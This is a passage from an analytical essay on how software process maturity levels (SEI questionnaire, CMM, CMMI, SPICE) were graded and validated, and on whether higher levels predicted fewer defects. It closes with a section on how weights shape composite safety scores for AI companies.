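Under the 1987 method, a trained team visited each contractor for at least three days and asked people from several projects a list of yes-or-no questions. One question was whether managers used a formal procedure to estimate costs. The team then asked for evidence for the answers, such as the three most recent reports.

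Each project received its own level, based on 85 of the questions. To qualify for a level, a project needed "yes" answers to at least 80% of all the questions and 90% of the most important ones, which the SEI marked with an asterisk. Above level 2, these pass marks applied to the combined questions from that level and the levels below it.

| Level | Questions added | Questions counted | "Yes" answers needed (80%) |
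|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 33 | 27 |
| 3 | 32 | 65 | 52 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 65 |
| 5 | 4 | 85 | 68 |

Suppose Brackwell, an invented contractor with a single project, answers yes to 30 of the 33 level 2 questions, or 91%, which is well above the first pass mark. Twelve of the 33 have asterisks, and Brackwell answers yes to only 10 of those, or 83%. That is below the second pass mark, so it stays at level 1. One of the two asterisked questions it misses asks whether managers sign off on their own schedules and cost estimates. If they start doing so, Brackwell will have 11 of the 12, or 92%, and move up to level 2.

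If those two failures were Brackwell's only "no" answers, it would have 83 of 85 questions right and still be at level 1. Fixing one of them would raise it to level 5. A competitor that had every practice from levels 2 to 4 and none from level 5 would have only 81 right but would be at level 5. All four level 5 questions have asterisks, but they make up no more than a tenth of the asterisked questions, so a project could fail all four and still reach level 5. The method was therefore partly compensatory, because strength at the lower levels could make up for weakness at the top, but strength at the top could not make up for weakness lower down.

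Humphrey and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they had set the pass marks "arbitrarily", to promote consistency and objectivity. If the pass mark for the asterisked questions had been 80%, Brackwell would have been at level 2 from the start. An organisation's overall level was the average of its projects' levels, so a contractor with one project at level 1 and another at level 3 was rated level 2, although neither project was at that level.

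### The argument over the grades

Bollinger and McGowan (1991), in *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, examined the statistical reliability of the grading method. They concluded that the SEI should abandon the method rather than try to improve it, because it was so badly flawed. They also wanted assessors to record how an organisation currently worked, preferably in diagrams.

Humphrey and Curtis (1991) replied in the same issue of *IEEE Software* with *Comments on 'a critical look'*. They argued that Bollinger and McGowan had misunderstood the purpose of the evaluations, how they worked in practice and the statistics behind the levels. They also pointed out that the SEI told evaluators not to base contract recommendations on maturity grades. Curtis later wrote that the SEI trained evaluators to compare bidders' strengths and weaknesses without scoring levels.

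If evaluators had always done this, the flaws in the grades would have mattered much less. But under the 1987 method, the results went to the council that advised on which bidder to choose. According to Jung and Goldenson, the Air Force also encouraged potential contractors to reach level 3. A level that buyers treat as a qualification has to be accurate enough for that purpose, whatever its designers advise.

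The SEI replaced the questionnaire as the basis for levels. Under the CMM, assessors judged 52 goals spread across the key process areas and rated each area as either fully satisfied or not satisfied. To reach a level, an organisation had to satisfy every area at that level and the levels below it, with no pass marks to allow for a few failures. This ended the anomaly that had let Brackwell's competitor reach level 5 without any level 5 practices. However, it made the boundaries between levels even sharper, because failing one of the 20 goals at level 2 now kept an organisation at level 1.

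Assessments also became more thorough. In the assessments Jung and Goldenson studied, from 2000 to 2002, a typical team looked at four projects and interviewed managers and about 30 technical staff. By then the SEI was replacing the CMM with Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which combined several related models. CMMI kept the staged levels but also let an organisation have each process rated separately. Its assessors used a four-point scale to rate how fully an organisation had implemented each practice, so they could record partial achievement.

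Bollinger and McGowan criticized the original method just as harshly in a 2009 update with the same title, *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*. They called the 85 answers an "astonishingly sparse data set" for assigning a label that could bar a company from federal contracts. They were much kinder to CMMI, describing its practices as necessary but not sufficient for the most important software.

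### When two teams rate the same organisation

Card (1992) discussed cases in which different teams assessed the same organisation and got inconsistent results. Goldenson and colleagues mention these cases but give no figures, so their account shows that teams sometimes disagreed but not how often.

Measuring how often assessors agreed would have been fairly simple, since it mainly requires a second team to assess the same organization. Yet a decade after the questionnaire came out, Fusaro, El Emam and Smith wrote in *The Internal Consistencies of the 1987 SEI Maturity Questionnaire* that they knew of no published study of agreement between assessors using the SEI's methods. As a precaution, the SEI recommended that a single team visit all the bidders for a contract. This makes a competition fairer, but it doesn't make levels from different competitions comparable.

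The closest evidence from that period comes from SPICE, the international project behind a later standard for software assessment. SPICE assessors rate individual processes, such as software design, instead of giving the whole organisation a level. To test agreement, the project's guidelines call for two groups with similar experience to attend the same interviews and read the same documents. The groups then rate the process without consulting each other. Goldenson and colleagues report two such tests, each in a different organisation:

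| Process | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Usual description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 77% | 0.59 | Moderate |
| Quality management | 78% | 0.70 | Substantial |

Raw agreement is almost identical, but kappa is lower for software design because those two groups would have agreed by chance about 44% of the time, compared with 27%.

These results are encouraging, but they cover only two processes, and sharing the evidence made agreement easier. Teams visiting separately would also interview different people and see different documents. The groups tended to agree less about the higher capability levels, where a buyer might most want a reliable rating.

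In a survey by the SPICE project, all 34 assessors who answered said that their team had found it moderately difficult at worst to reach a consensus. This is weak evidence that another team would have agreed with them, since a team that reaches consensus easily may just have a persuasive leader. About a quarter of the assessors, and 10 of the 27 respondents from the organisations they had assessed, thought the results depended too much on the team's expertise and judgement.

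Jung and Goldenson describe a CMMI pilot in which two parallel teams each rated 79 goals. The teams disagreed on five, or about 6%, each time because new material was hard to interpret.

Even so, a disagreement rate of 6% could be a serious problem when an organisation has to pass every goal. Suppose one team passes an organisation on all 20 of the CMM's level 2 goals, and a second team has a 6% chance of disagreeing about each. The second team would pass all 20 only 29% of the time (0.94 to the power of 20), and would put the organisation at level 1 the rest of the time. Real teams should do better, because they will rarely disagree about goals that an organisation clearly meets. But high agreement on individual goals doesn't guarantee similar agreement on the level.

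### Do the answers fit together?

Most researchers tested reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which was cheaper than sending a second team. It measures how consistent the answers from a single round of assessments are with one another. Humphrey and Curtis had cited an alpha of 0.9 for the level 2 and 3 questions in their 1991 reply, without giving details of the study.

Fusaro and colleagues tried to confirm that figure with two groups of experienced software maintainers, whom the original researchers had recruited through professional conferences. Each person answered questions about their own department. Alpha was 0.84 for 40 people answering 25 of the questions, and 0.92 for 39 people answering 56. Since alpha rises with the number of questions, Fusaro and colleagues also estimated it for all 85, and got about 0.94 from both groups. SPICE's ratings of process capability did slightly better,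 with alphas of 0.91 and 0.96 from only 17 and 18 items.

All of the estimates for the full questionnaire pass the usual 0.9 threshold, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because an average correlation of only about 0.16 between 85 questions is enough to give an alpha of 0.94. Alpha also can't detect the problem that Card raised, because nobody rated the same department twice. If some people rated their departments generously throughout and others rated theirs strictly, alpha would rise while the ratings became less accurate.

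Jung and Goldenson had better data, from hundreds of assessments by trained teams. They found three dimensions, which match the CMM's levels except that levels 4 and 5 merge. Earlier, smaller studies had found other patterns. Curtis, for example, used questionnaires from three organisations and found dimensions that cut across the levels, such as quality assurance and "planfulness".

If Jung and Goldenson's three dimensions are real, a single level combines three different abilities: running individual projects, standardising work across the organisation, and managing with numbers. An organisation could be good at standardising work but poor at running individual projects, like Larkfield in the first section's example, and its level would not show this. A buyer would learn more from three separate ratings. The finding also gives little reason to treat levels 4 and 5 as distinct, although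 only 78 of the assessments covered all five levels.

In that group of 78, alpha for the level 2 areas was a perfect 1, but that score depends on a single organisation. Only one of the 78 was at level 1, and it evidently failed all the level 2 areas in the analysis while the other 77 passed them all.

There is also reason to doubt that the three dimensions are separate abilities. If every organisation developed in the order that the CMM prescribes and satisfied all of a level's areas at once, then among the 408 organisations that teams assessed on both level 2 and level 3, about 94% would have passed the level 2 areas and 71% the level 3 areas. The correlation between a level 2 area and a level 3 area would be only about 0.4, compared with 1 between two areas at the same level. Factor analysis could easily report two dimensions, even though all the organisations had developed in the same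 order.

A more direct test would be to count exceptions to the prescribed order, which Jung and Goldenson recommended examining in future research.

### Who decided the order?

James Bach, a process specialist at the software company Borland, thought the order of the levels had no proper basis. In *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994), he argued that the model had no formal theory behind it and rested on the experience of "very knowledgeable people", so a different model based on other experts' experience would be just as credible. He also considered the empirical support vague, because success stories about the CMM might only show that people do well when they work together on anything.

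Bach also gave examples of practices that seemed to be at the wrong level. Training was at level 3, though he thought it was especially useful to a disorganised company. Borland reviewed its finished projects to learn from mistakes, which looked to him like defect prevention, a level 5 practice, yet Borland, like Microsoft, would have been at level 1. Bach suspected that level 1 companies could usefully adopt most of the model's practices, depending on their circumstances.

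Curtis replied that the order came from a quality-management principle that nobody can improve a process until they can repeat it, just as a golf instructor can't correct a swing that is different every time. Peer reviews, in which programmers check one another's work, are very effective but are among the first things a team drops when it faces an absurd deadline, so a company should learn to set realistic schedules, at level 2, before relying on reviews, at level 3. Similarly, detailed measurements, at level 4, mean little if each project works differently.

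This argument is plausible for some parts of the order, but it doesn't cover every practice. Curtis said that nothing in the CMM stopped organisations from adopting higher-level practices early. He even recommended that they set up a group near the start to oversee process improvement, although the CMM lists this at level 3. The levels are therefore reasonable as flexible advice, but harder to defend as a grading rule that gives no credit for practices adopted early.

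As evidence, Curtis cited case studies and the more than 500 software professionals who reviewed drafts of the CMM. Their review supports the choice of practices, but it is still expert opinion, which Bach had objected to. Curtis added that the SEI would have liked to run a controlled experiment but had found few volunteers for the control group.

Bach and Curtis both saw a danger in organisations pursuing a higher level instead of better processes, which Bach called "level envy". Curtis recalled executives in the early 1990s repeating the slogan "Level 5 by 1995!", and wrote in his reply that they had since lowered their target to level 2 or 3.

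In 1999 Bach added that the CMM was useful as a list of issues to consider, but not as a philosophy of engineering. He later reposted the essay on his website, Satisfice, with a note comparing the model's basis to that of "Galenic medicine with its humors".

Curtis was right that a controlled experiment would have been difficult, but testing the order doesn't require one. The SEI's database of assessments recorded which areas each organisation had satisfied, so SEI researchers could have counted the exceptions to the order. Outsiders could not, because the SEI kept the individual records confidential.

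## Did organisations at higher maturity levels produce better software?

Assessors can agree on an organisation's maturity level and still be rating the wrong things, so the level's value depends on whether it predicts how the organisation performs. Researchers have tested this since the early 1990s by comparing software maturity ratings with defects, costs and schedules.

The clearest answer would come from an experiment in which researchers raised the maturity level of randomly chosen companies, left the others alone, and counted the defects in each group's software. Nobody seems to have run one, so the evidence comes from companies that were not assigned to their levels at random. If Brackwell, the invented contractor from the previous section, reaches level 3 and its software gets better, the cause may be the new practices, but it may also be the talented manager who introduced them,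 an easier set of contracts, or three more years of experience.

### Success stories

The weakest evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own progress. One software unit at Motorola cut its defects by 86%, from 890 to about 126 per million lines of code (converted to equivalent lines of assembly language), as it rose from level 2 to level 5. *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (Agrawal and Chari, 2007) takes this result from a 1997 article by Diaz and Sligo, who also reported that development was about eight times as fast at level 5 as at level 1.

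The SEI asked 20 early adopters of its model for similar accounts and got usable data from 13, including Motorola, Hewlett-Packard and Texas Instruments. *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues, 1994) reports that five of the 13 had tracked the defects customers found after release. These defects fell by 10% to 94% a year, with a median of 39%. One organisation kept up the 39% rate for nine years, which would eliminate about 99% of its defect reports. Five organisations estimated their financial return, and the median was five dollars for every dollar spent.

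Some of these gains had other likely causes. The organisation with the largest rise in productivity had compared two projects, one without the new practices and a later one with them. The applications were very similar, and many of the same staff worked on both, so they must have learned a lot the first time. Of the two organisations whose defect reports fell fastest, one had started with an unusually high number of defects. The other had issued a major release near the start of the period and added much less new code afterwards. At the Phoenix site of the computer company Bull HN, customer defect reports fell by 7–10% a year, but the company was also making severe staff cuts, and a smaller workforce may have written less software.

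Herbsleb and colleagues acknowledged these problems. They noted that most organisations had supplied only some of the measures requested, so a reported gain in productivity might have come with an unreported loss of quality. They also wrote that all the participants had had good experiences, and that the data came from successful divisions and projects. They therefore described the results as showing what was possible rather than typical.

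Selection bias can make a method that does nothing look effective. Suppose 100 companies adopt the CMM and it has no effect, so that defects rise at half of them and fall at the other half for unrelated reasons. If only the companies where defects fell publish their results, readers will find 50 success stories and no failures. El Emam and Birk (1999), in *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability*, add that companies with poor processes rarely keep good records of defects or effort. A company willing to report a failure may therefore have no figures to publish.

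### Asking the people involved

Surveys can reach organisations that would not write articles about themselves. Goldenson and Herbsleb (1995), in *After the Appraisal*, sampled 61 assessments from 1992 and 1993 in the United States and Canada. They contacted 167 people who had seen what happened after the assessments and received 138 replies, covering 56 of the assessments. About 80% of respondents at level 3 rated their organisation's ability to meet schedules as good or excellent, compared with 39% at level 1. Respondents at higher levels also gave better ratings for product quality, productivity and morale. El Emam and Birk report that the link between maturity level and meeting budgets was not statistically significant.

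The high response rate is reassuring, and the respondents weren't all enthusiasts. About a quarter said nothing much had changed since the assessment, and over two-thirds said improvement had cost more than they expected. Project managers, senior developers and the staff in charge of process improvement gave similar answers, so the results don't just reflect the views of people whose jobs depended on the CMM.

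The main threat to these results is that respondents rated their own organisation's performance. They generally knew its maturity level, and that could affect their ratings directly. Someone who has just helped an organisation reach level 3 may well feel better about its schedules, even if projects finish as late as before. Goldenson and Herbsleb argued that the answers would be useful as long as people who called their performance "excellent" or "good" usually did perform better than those who called it "fair" or "poor", but that could be true even if knowing the level biased the ratings. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of responses, because up to three people described the same organisation.

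El Emam and Birk used a stronger design to study ISO/IEC 15504, the standard that came out of the SPICE project. Trained assessors rated each project's design, coding and testing processes. The assessment's sponsor, or a delegate, then rated the project's performance on six measures, from "poor" to "excellent". The data came from a 1996–1998 trial of the draft standard that covered 44 organisations or parts of organisations. El Emam and Birk analysed those with more than 50 IT staff separately from smaller ones.

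The table shows the correlations between the assessors' ratings and the sponsors' judgements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Performance measure | Design, large | Coding, large | Testing, large | Design, small | Coding, small | Testing, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting budget | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.06 | -0.12 | -0.01 |
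| Meeting schedule | 0.68 | 0.45 | -0.16 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Customer satisfaction | 0.47 | 0.33 | -0.05 | 0.04 | -0.23 | 0.00 |
| Meeting requirements | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.22 | -0.23 | -0.01 |
| Productivity | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | -0.18 |
| Staff morale | 0.55 | 0.52 | -0.20 | 0.12 | -0.06 | -0.18 |
| Projects | 27 | 14 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

In large organisations, a well-managed design process was associated with better performance on almost every measure, while good testing was associated only with higher productivity. In small organisations, hardly anything was related except design and keeping to schedule. El Emam and Birk counted 8 of the 36 correlations as both large enough to matter and statistically significant, but that may be too many. They set a strict significance threshold because they ran many tests, but the schedule result for small organisations and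 the productivity result for testing don't seem to meet it, because the estimated effects are only 1.6 and 1.8 times their standard errors.

El Emam and Birk suggested that the ratings might be unsuitable for small organisations, or that good processes might matter less there. A team of six can resolve misunderstandings by talking, which makes documented procedures less valuable. But Goldenson and Herbsleb had found that small organisations benefited as much as large ones, so the effect of size remains uncertain, and neither study counted defects.

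### Records that companies had to keep

Lawlis and colleagues used records of past US Air Force contracts rather than opinions. According to El Emam and Birk, Lawlis's team compared contractors' CMM levels with two indices, one for how far actual costs departed from planned costs and one for how far a project ran ahead of or behind schedule. Projects at higher levels generally came closer to their planned costs and schedules. El Emam and Goldenson later reanalysed the data to address some methodological questions and reached the same conclusions.

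Because defence contracts required these figures, contractors had to report bad results as well as good ones. This makes the evidence more trustworthy than the success stories, but a contractor can hit its targets by setting easy ones. If Brackwell plans a twelve-month project and finishes on time, it will look better than a competitor that planned eight months and took ten, although the competitor delivered sooner. Planning and tracking projects is most of what the CMM requires at level 2, so a link between maturity level and meeting plans shows that the level reflects something real, but not that the software was better.

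Other researchers studied projects within one or two companies and found mixed results. El Emam and Birk report that Krishnan and Kellner found fewer delivered defects where a company had implemented more of the CMM's key process areas, after allowing for the size of the software and the ability of the staff. McGarry and colleagues studied 15 projects in one organisation and found no strong relationship between ratings and performance, although every correlation was in the expected direction. Gopal and colleagues studied 34 projects at two Indian firms and found that practices such as training and peer review were associated with less rework but more effort overall, while practices such as managing requirements were associated with less effort but longer schedules.

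### One firm over many years

The most detailed evidence on defects comes from *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000), which followed a single major IT company as its maturity level changed. The study used data on 30 of the company's software products to examine whether higher quality requires more work and later delivery.

Testers found fewer defects, relative to product size, in products that the company developed at higher CMM levels. The practices added effort for reviews and documentation, but the company saved more effort by having fewer mistakes to correct. Overall, both effort and development time fell.

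Agrawal and Chari report that a 1% improvement in maturity went with a 1.589% increase in quality, which Harter and colleagues measured as lines of code per defect. This is an odd statistic for an ordinal scale, since no company can become 1% more mature. If the relationship holds along the whole scale, going from level 1 to level 2 doubles the maturity score and so triples quality (2 to the power of 1.589), whereas going from level 4 to level 5 raises quality by only 43%. Those predictions depend on the SEI's choice to number the levels from 1 to 5, so the direction of the result is much more trustworthy than its exact size.

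*Process Maturity and Software Quality* (Harter and Slaughter, 2000) examined about 33 products that an IT company had developed over 12 years, and measured quality at three stages. The evidence for a direct effect of maturity was strong during development, weaker in the customer's acceptance tests, and weakest once the product was in use. In the paper's simpler analysis, the effect on products in use narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. However, products with fewer defects at one stage also tended to have fewer at the next, so early improvements could still benefit users indirectly.

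### Did maturity prevent the serious defects?

A count of defects treats a misspelt menu the same as a crash, so it can fall much faster than the number of serious errors. Hewlett-Packard set out to cut both its overall defect density and its serious errors tenfold. After nine years it had reduced defect density sixfold, but critical and serious errors by a factor of only 2.5. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2012) cites this as one of the few earlier attempts to look at severity.

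Harter and colleagues studied 7,545 defects in an inventory management system of 7.7 million lines of code, which one division of a large IT company built for a major customer over twenty years. Testers found 6,190 of the defects before the customer accepted the software (development defects), and users found the other 1,355 afterwards (production defects). During the same period, the division rose from level 1 to level 5.

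The records were unusually good. Outside teams assessed the division's level. The developer and the customer both rated each project's complexity and the clarity of its requirements before work began, and they checked each other's defect reports. A defect counted as severe if it crashed the program or stopped an important function from working, and as minor otherwise. About 58% of development defects and 61% of production defects were severe.

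Harter and colleagues then fitted a probit model, which estimates the probability that a given defect is severe:

P(severe) = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × level + b₂ × size + b₃ × complexity + b₄ × ambiguity + interactions)

Φ converts any number into a probability. "Ambiguity" is how unclear the requirements were. The interaction terms multiply the maturity level by each of the other factors, so a higher level can make more difference to, say, a complex project than to a simple one. For production defects, the model also includes the share of development defects that were severe.

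On an average project, the share of defects that were severe was about 3 percentage points lower in development and 14 points lower in production for each additional maturity level. The table shows how the model's predictions differ between kinds of project.

| Kind of project | Development, level 1 | Development, level 5 | Production, level 1 | Production, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 64% | 53% | 80% | 26% |
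| Less complex | 61% | 60% | 77% | 37% |
| More complex | 66% | 45% | 83% | 17% |
| Smaller | 58% | 61% | 79% | 33% |
| Larger | 69% | 44% | 81% | 20% |
| Clearer requirements | 64% | 47% | 78% | 24% |
| Less clear requirements | 63% | 59% | 82% | 29% |

A higher maturity level made a large difference to development defects in complex projects and almost none in simple ones. "Complex" here means only half a standard deviation above average. The pattern for size was similar. This makes sense if the CMM mainly helps people coordinate, since a small, simple program needs little coordination.

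Unclear requirements removed most of the benefit of higher maturity for development defects. Between levels 1 and 5, the share of these defects that were severe fell by 17 percentage points when requirements were clear, but by only 4 when they were unclear. A careful process can ensure that programmers follow the specification, but it can't help much if nobody knows what the customer wants. For production defects, the severe share fell by more than 50 points whether or not requirements were clear, and the interaction between maturity level and clarity of requirements was not statistically significant.

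All these percentages describe the mix of defects, not their number. If Brackwell cuts its severe defects from 60 to 30 and its minor ones from 40 to 20, its software is much better, but the severe share is still 60%. The share could also fall because testers at a well-organised company record more trivial problems. The earlier studies make this less worrying because they found defects became less common at higher levels, but the 2012 results alone don't establish that users met fewer serious failures.

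The result for development defects also depends heavily on the model. The unadjusted correlation between maturity level and severity was effectively zero (-0.009). Later projects were more complex, which could have hidden a real benefit. But when Harter and colleagues adjusted for complexity, size and clarity, the effect of maturity level was significant at the usual 5% threshold only if they also included interaction terms. The result for production defects is more robust. The unadjusted correlation was -0.15, and the effect was clear with and without the interaction terms.

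The reported averages imply that the 7,545 defects came from only about 70 projects. Defects in the same project share managers, staff and deadlines, so they aren't independent tests of the CMM. A few projects that went badly for reasons unrelated to their maturity level could contribute hundreds of severe defects. Harter and colleagues don't say whether they allowed for this when calculating statistical significance.

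### Maturity or the passage of time?

Studying a single firm removes many other explanations, such as differences between companies. The division used the same programming language throughout, and its hiring policies, management structure and development method stayed consistent. Harter and colleagues also checked team experience, staff turnover, team size and the number of releases, and none had a significant effect.

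However, they did not include calendar time in the model, and the division's level mostly rose over time. Over twenty years, computers became faster, testing tools improved, the developer learned how inventory systems fail, and the customer learned to explain what it needed. If any of these changes made severe defects rarer, the model's estimate of the CMM's effect would include that improvement. Checking team experience only partly deals with this, because lessons can survive in an organisation's tools, tests and documents even when a project has a new team.

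The best evidence against a simple time trend comes from the thirteenth year, when the division fell from level 3 to level 2 before recovering a year later. If only time mattered, quality should have kept improving. Harter and colleagues plotted the level against the share of severe defects and concluded that the two moved in opposite directions, but they didn't test this reversal separately. One bad year is also weak evidence, because something else, such as losing a few key people, could have lowered both the rating and the quality of the software.

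The estimates for the highest levels are the most exposed to this problem, because the division was at level 5 only in the final years. Harter and colleagues don't mention an assessment at level 4, so the model's predictions for that level are largely interpolated between levels 3 and 5. CMMI also replaced the CMM in 2002, so "level 5" near the end of the study was measured with a different instrument than "level 1" near the beginning.

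A better test would follow several firms that changed level at different times and check whether each firm's defects changed when its level did. Improvements that reached the whole industry at once would also affect firms whose levels had not changed, so researchers could subtract them.

Data from more firms would also help. The 2000 studies and the 2012 study share two authors, describe similar divisions doing similar work, and probably drew on the same company. If so, they are closer to one very detailed case than to three independent confirmations. Unlike the Motorola story, though, this case includes data on individual defects, audited records and a year in which things got worse.

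### Comparing different companies

Evidence from many companies is less detailed and less favourable. *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density* (Shah, Morisio and Torchiano, 2012) analysed 61 industrial projects and found no statistically significant difference in defect density between companies with and without a CMMI assessment.

That comparison is a poor test of the levels, because the assessed group includes level 1 companies and a company without an assessment may have excellent practices. Comparing the levels with each other is more useful, and *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality* (Shah, 2014) gives the figures. The right-hand column shows separate benchmarks for each level from Capers Jones, a consultant whose company also supplied the data on the 61 projects.

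| Group | Projects | Average defects per 1,000 lines | Jones's benchmark: delivered defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not assessed | 29 | 13.5 | |
| Level 1 | 9 | 13.9 | 0.75 |
| Level 3 | 14 | 12.1 | 0.27 |
| Level 5 | 9 | 11.7 | 0.05 |

Level 3 projects had 13% fewer defects than level 1 projects, a statistically significant difference. The further fall between levels 3 and 5 was not significant. Shah and colleagues compared only neighbouring groups, but the 16% gap between levels 1 and 5 is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The data therefore show a small relationship between maturity level and defects. Shah and colleagues concluded that process has an effect on quality "but smaller than one might expect".

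Jones's benchmarks imply a far larger effect, with 15 times as many delivered defects at level 1 as at level 5. Part of the gap may arise because the two columns count different things. Shah describes the projects' figures as defects found, which could include many that testers fixed before delivery. A mature company that tests thoroughly might find nearly as many defects as an immature one but let far fewer reach its customers. In a paper with colleagues, however, Shah describes the same figures as delivered defects, which would make the two columns very hard to reconcile.

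Some of the data may also have been estimated rather than measured. El Emam and Birk explain that Jones's earlier company, Software Productivity Research, asked project teams to reconstruct missing effort figures from memory. When a client hadn't counted its defects, the company estimated them from similar clients that had. If the analysts used maturity to judge which clients were similar, they could have built the expected relationship between maturity and defects into the data. Shah doesn't say whether any of the 61 projects' figures were estimated in these ways, and acknowledges that he had no control over how the companies or Jones collected them.

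Shah also analysed 93 NASA projects, grouping them by how far they complied with the CMM's key process areas. Projects with high compliance had an average defect density 27% lower than those with low compliance. The difference was significant between low and medium compliance, but not between medium and high. As with the 61 projects, most of the detectable benefit came from leaving the bottom of the scale. Shah did not adjust for project size or difficulty in either analysis.

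Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects from four organisations at level 5, the top of the scale. They tested about ten factors that might affect a project, including staff skill, schedule pressure and changes to the requirements. Only the size of the software had a significant effect on effort, development time or defects. They concluded that highly mature processes make results more uniform by reducing the influence of factors other than size.

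Their data can't support much of that conclusion, because they include no projects from lower levels. Instead, the researchers pointed to older studies in which standard models had predicted effort much less accurately, but those studies covered different kinds of software and different periods. Failing to find an effect in a few dozen projects also doesn't show that none exists. The organisations chose which projects to submit, and most of those projects had good specifications that changed little, so the data included few cases that could show how bad specifications affect projects at level 5.

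Defects were hard to predict even at level 5. Agrawal and Chari's predictions were off by an average of about 12% for effort and development time, but about 49% for defects. Software size explained only about a third of the variation in defects. A customer who knows that a supplier is at level 5 therefore knows rather little about how many defects its next product will contain.

### Who did the research

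The SEI created the CMM, promoted it, and published both the collection of success stories and the survey. People who have spent years on a model tend to believe in it, and this can affect which organisations they approach, which outcomes they measure and which results they write up. This doesn't mean the SEI's researchers misled anyone, and they published caveats that weaken their own findings, along with many complaints from respondents. But a sceptic would want similar results from researchers with no stake in the model.

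El Emam and Birk wrote that, given the "large vested interests" among people who assess software processes, studies with disappointing results might never reach a journal. Editors also prefer significant results, so researchers may not submit the others. Taken together, the published studies would then exaggerate the benefits, even if each was accurate. With enough similar studies, one can estimate how many unpublished failures it would take to overturn the overall result. That is difficult here because one team counted defects, another compared costs with plans, and another asked managers for their opinions.

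In their literature review, El Emam and Birk described ten statistical studies of various maturity models. Almost all found that better ratings were associated with better performance on at least one measure, but the measure varied from study to study. They considered the evidence equivocal on when maturity helps. For example, one earlier study found that standard procedures were associated with success in small organisations but not in large ones, while El Emam and Birk found the opposite.

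Some biases can make the CMM look less effective than it is. Assessors sometimes gave organisations the wrong level, and random errors of this kind make a real relationship look weaker. In TechTarget's *CMMI*, an interviewee who appears to be Bill Curtis said that some assessments of level 5 companies had been inaccurate, but that assessments were improving. Companies at low levels also count fewer of their defects, so they can look better than they are or drop out of studies. Both problems could help explain why comparisons between companies found smaller differences than the study of one carefully audited firm.

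The same interviewee said that having a mature process "doesn't mean I don't have defects", and that neither the CMM nor CMMI is a quality standard. Buyers who treated a maturity level as a guarantee of good software expected more than even its supporters promised.

### How strong is the link?

Organisations at higher maturity levels tended to produce better software, but the link is modest and its size is uncertain. Selection and chance are unlikely to explain all of it, since it appears in contract records, audited defect reports and comparisons between companies. The dramatic reductions in defects come mostly from success stories and one consultant's benchmarks. In the 61 projects, the average difference in defects between the bottom and the top of the scale was only 16%.

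The relationship is probably partly causal. Reviewing designs and controlling changes are sensible ways to prevent mistakes, and severe defects declined most on the large, complex projects where such practices should matter most. But none of these studies separates the effect of the practices from that of good management, which could produce both a high rating and good software. Even in the study that comes closest, ordinary learning over twenty years could also explain the improvement.

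The benefits were clearest in large organisations and on large or complex projects, and unclear requirements often reduced them. The evidence is also better for moving from level 1 to level 3 than for going further. A buyer who wanted a large system with a clear specification had some reason to prefer a level 3 contractor to a level 1 one. Buyers had much less reason to pay extra for level 5, or to reject a small firm because of its level.

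## What do weights and averages do to a composite score?

To reach a CMM level, an organisation had to meet every required goal. Most scores for AI companies are averages instead, so they depend on each indicator's weight and on whether a good result on one indicator can make up for a bad result on another. Designers usually decide both by judgement, and the scores don't always work as intended.

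### Weights as exchange rates

A weighted average of k indicators is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where each x is a company's score on one indicator, each w is that indicator's nominal weight, and the weights add up to 1. Dividing one weight by another gives a rate of exchange. For Larkfield, the invented developer from the first section, dangerous-capability tests have a weight of 0.3 and protection against theft has 0.1. If Larkfield's testing score falls by 10 points, it can restore its total by raising its theft-protection score by 30.

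SaferAI's weights imply steeper trade-offs between criteria. Its 2025 scoring sheet gave coverage of known risks in the literature a weight of 5% and third-party expertise about 0.5%, so a company that lost 5 points on the first would have needed about 50 extra points on the second to make up for it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's study of twelve companies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain that the team set the weights according to its own view of what matters for managing risk.

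Weights in a composite score determine how much of a gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another, but most people read them as statements of importance. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe a common procedure in which experts receive 100 tokens and put more of them on the indicators they consider more important. A weight is only the amount that one point on an indicator adds to the score, so its effect depends on the indicator's scale. Many indices rescale each indicator so that the worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose companies spend between 1% and 2% of their budgets on security, and report anywhere from none to all of their incidents. After rescaling, if the weights are equal, spending an extra 1% of the budget on security raises the score as much as going from reporting no incidents to reporting all of them.

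### Equal weights, unequal influence

Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, weighting each indicator at one third. The dean then checks how much each indicator matters by calculating its squared correlation with the total score.

Suppose the three indicators are unrelated, but publication scores have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The variance of the total is (7 + 1 + 1)/9, or 1. The squared correlation with the total is 7/9, or 0.78, for publications and 1/9, or 0.11, for each of the others. The paper mistakenly gives the smaller figure as 1/63. Publications largely decide the ranking because staff differ much more in publications than in the other two indicators.

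The dean can remove this problem by dividing each score by its standard deviation, so that every indicator has a variance of 1. Correlations between indicators can still give them unequal influence on the total. Suppose teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The total of the three scores then has a variance of 3 + 2 × 0.7, or 4.4. The squared correlation with the total is 1/4.4, or 0.23, for publications, and 1.7²/4.4, or 0.66, for each of the others. A researcher could complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

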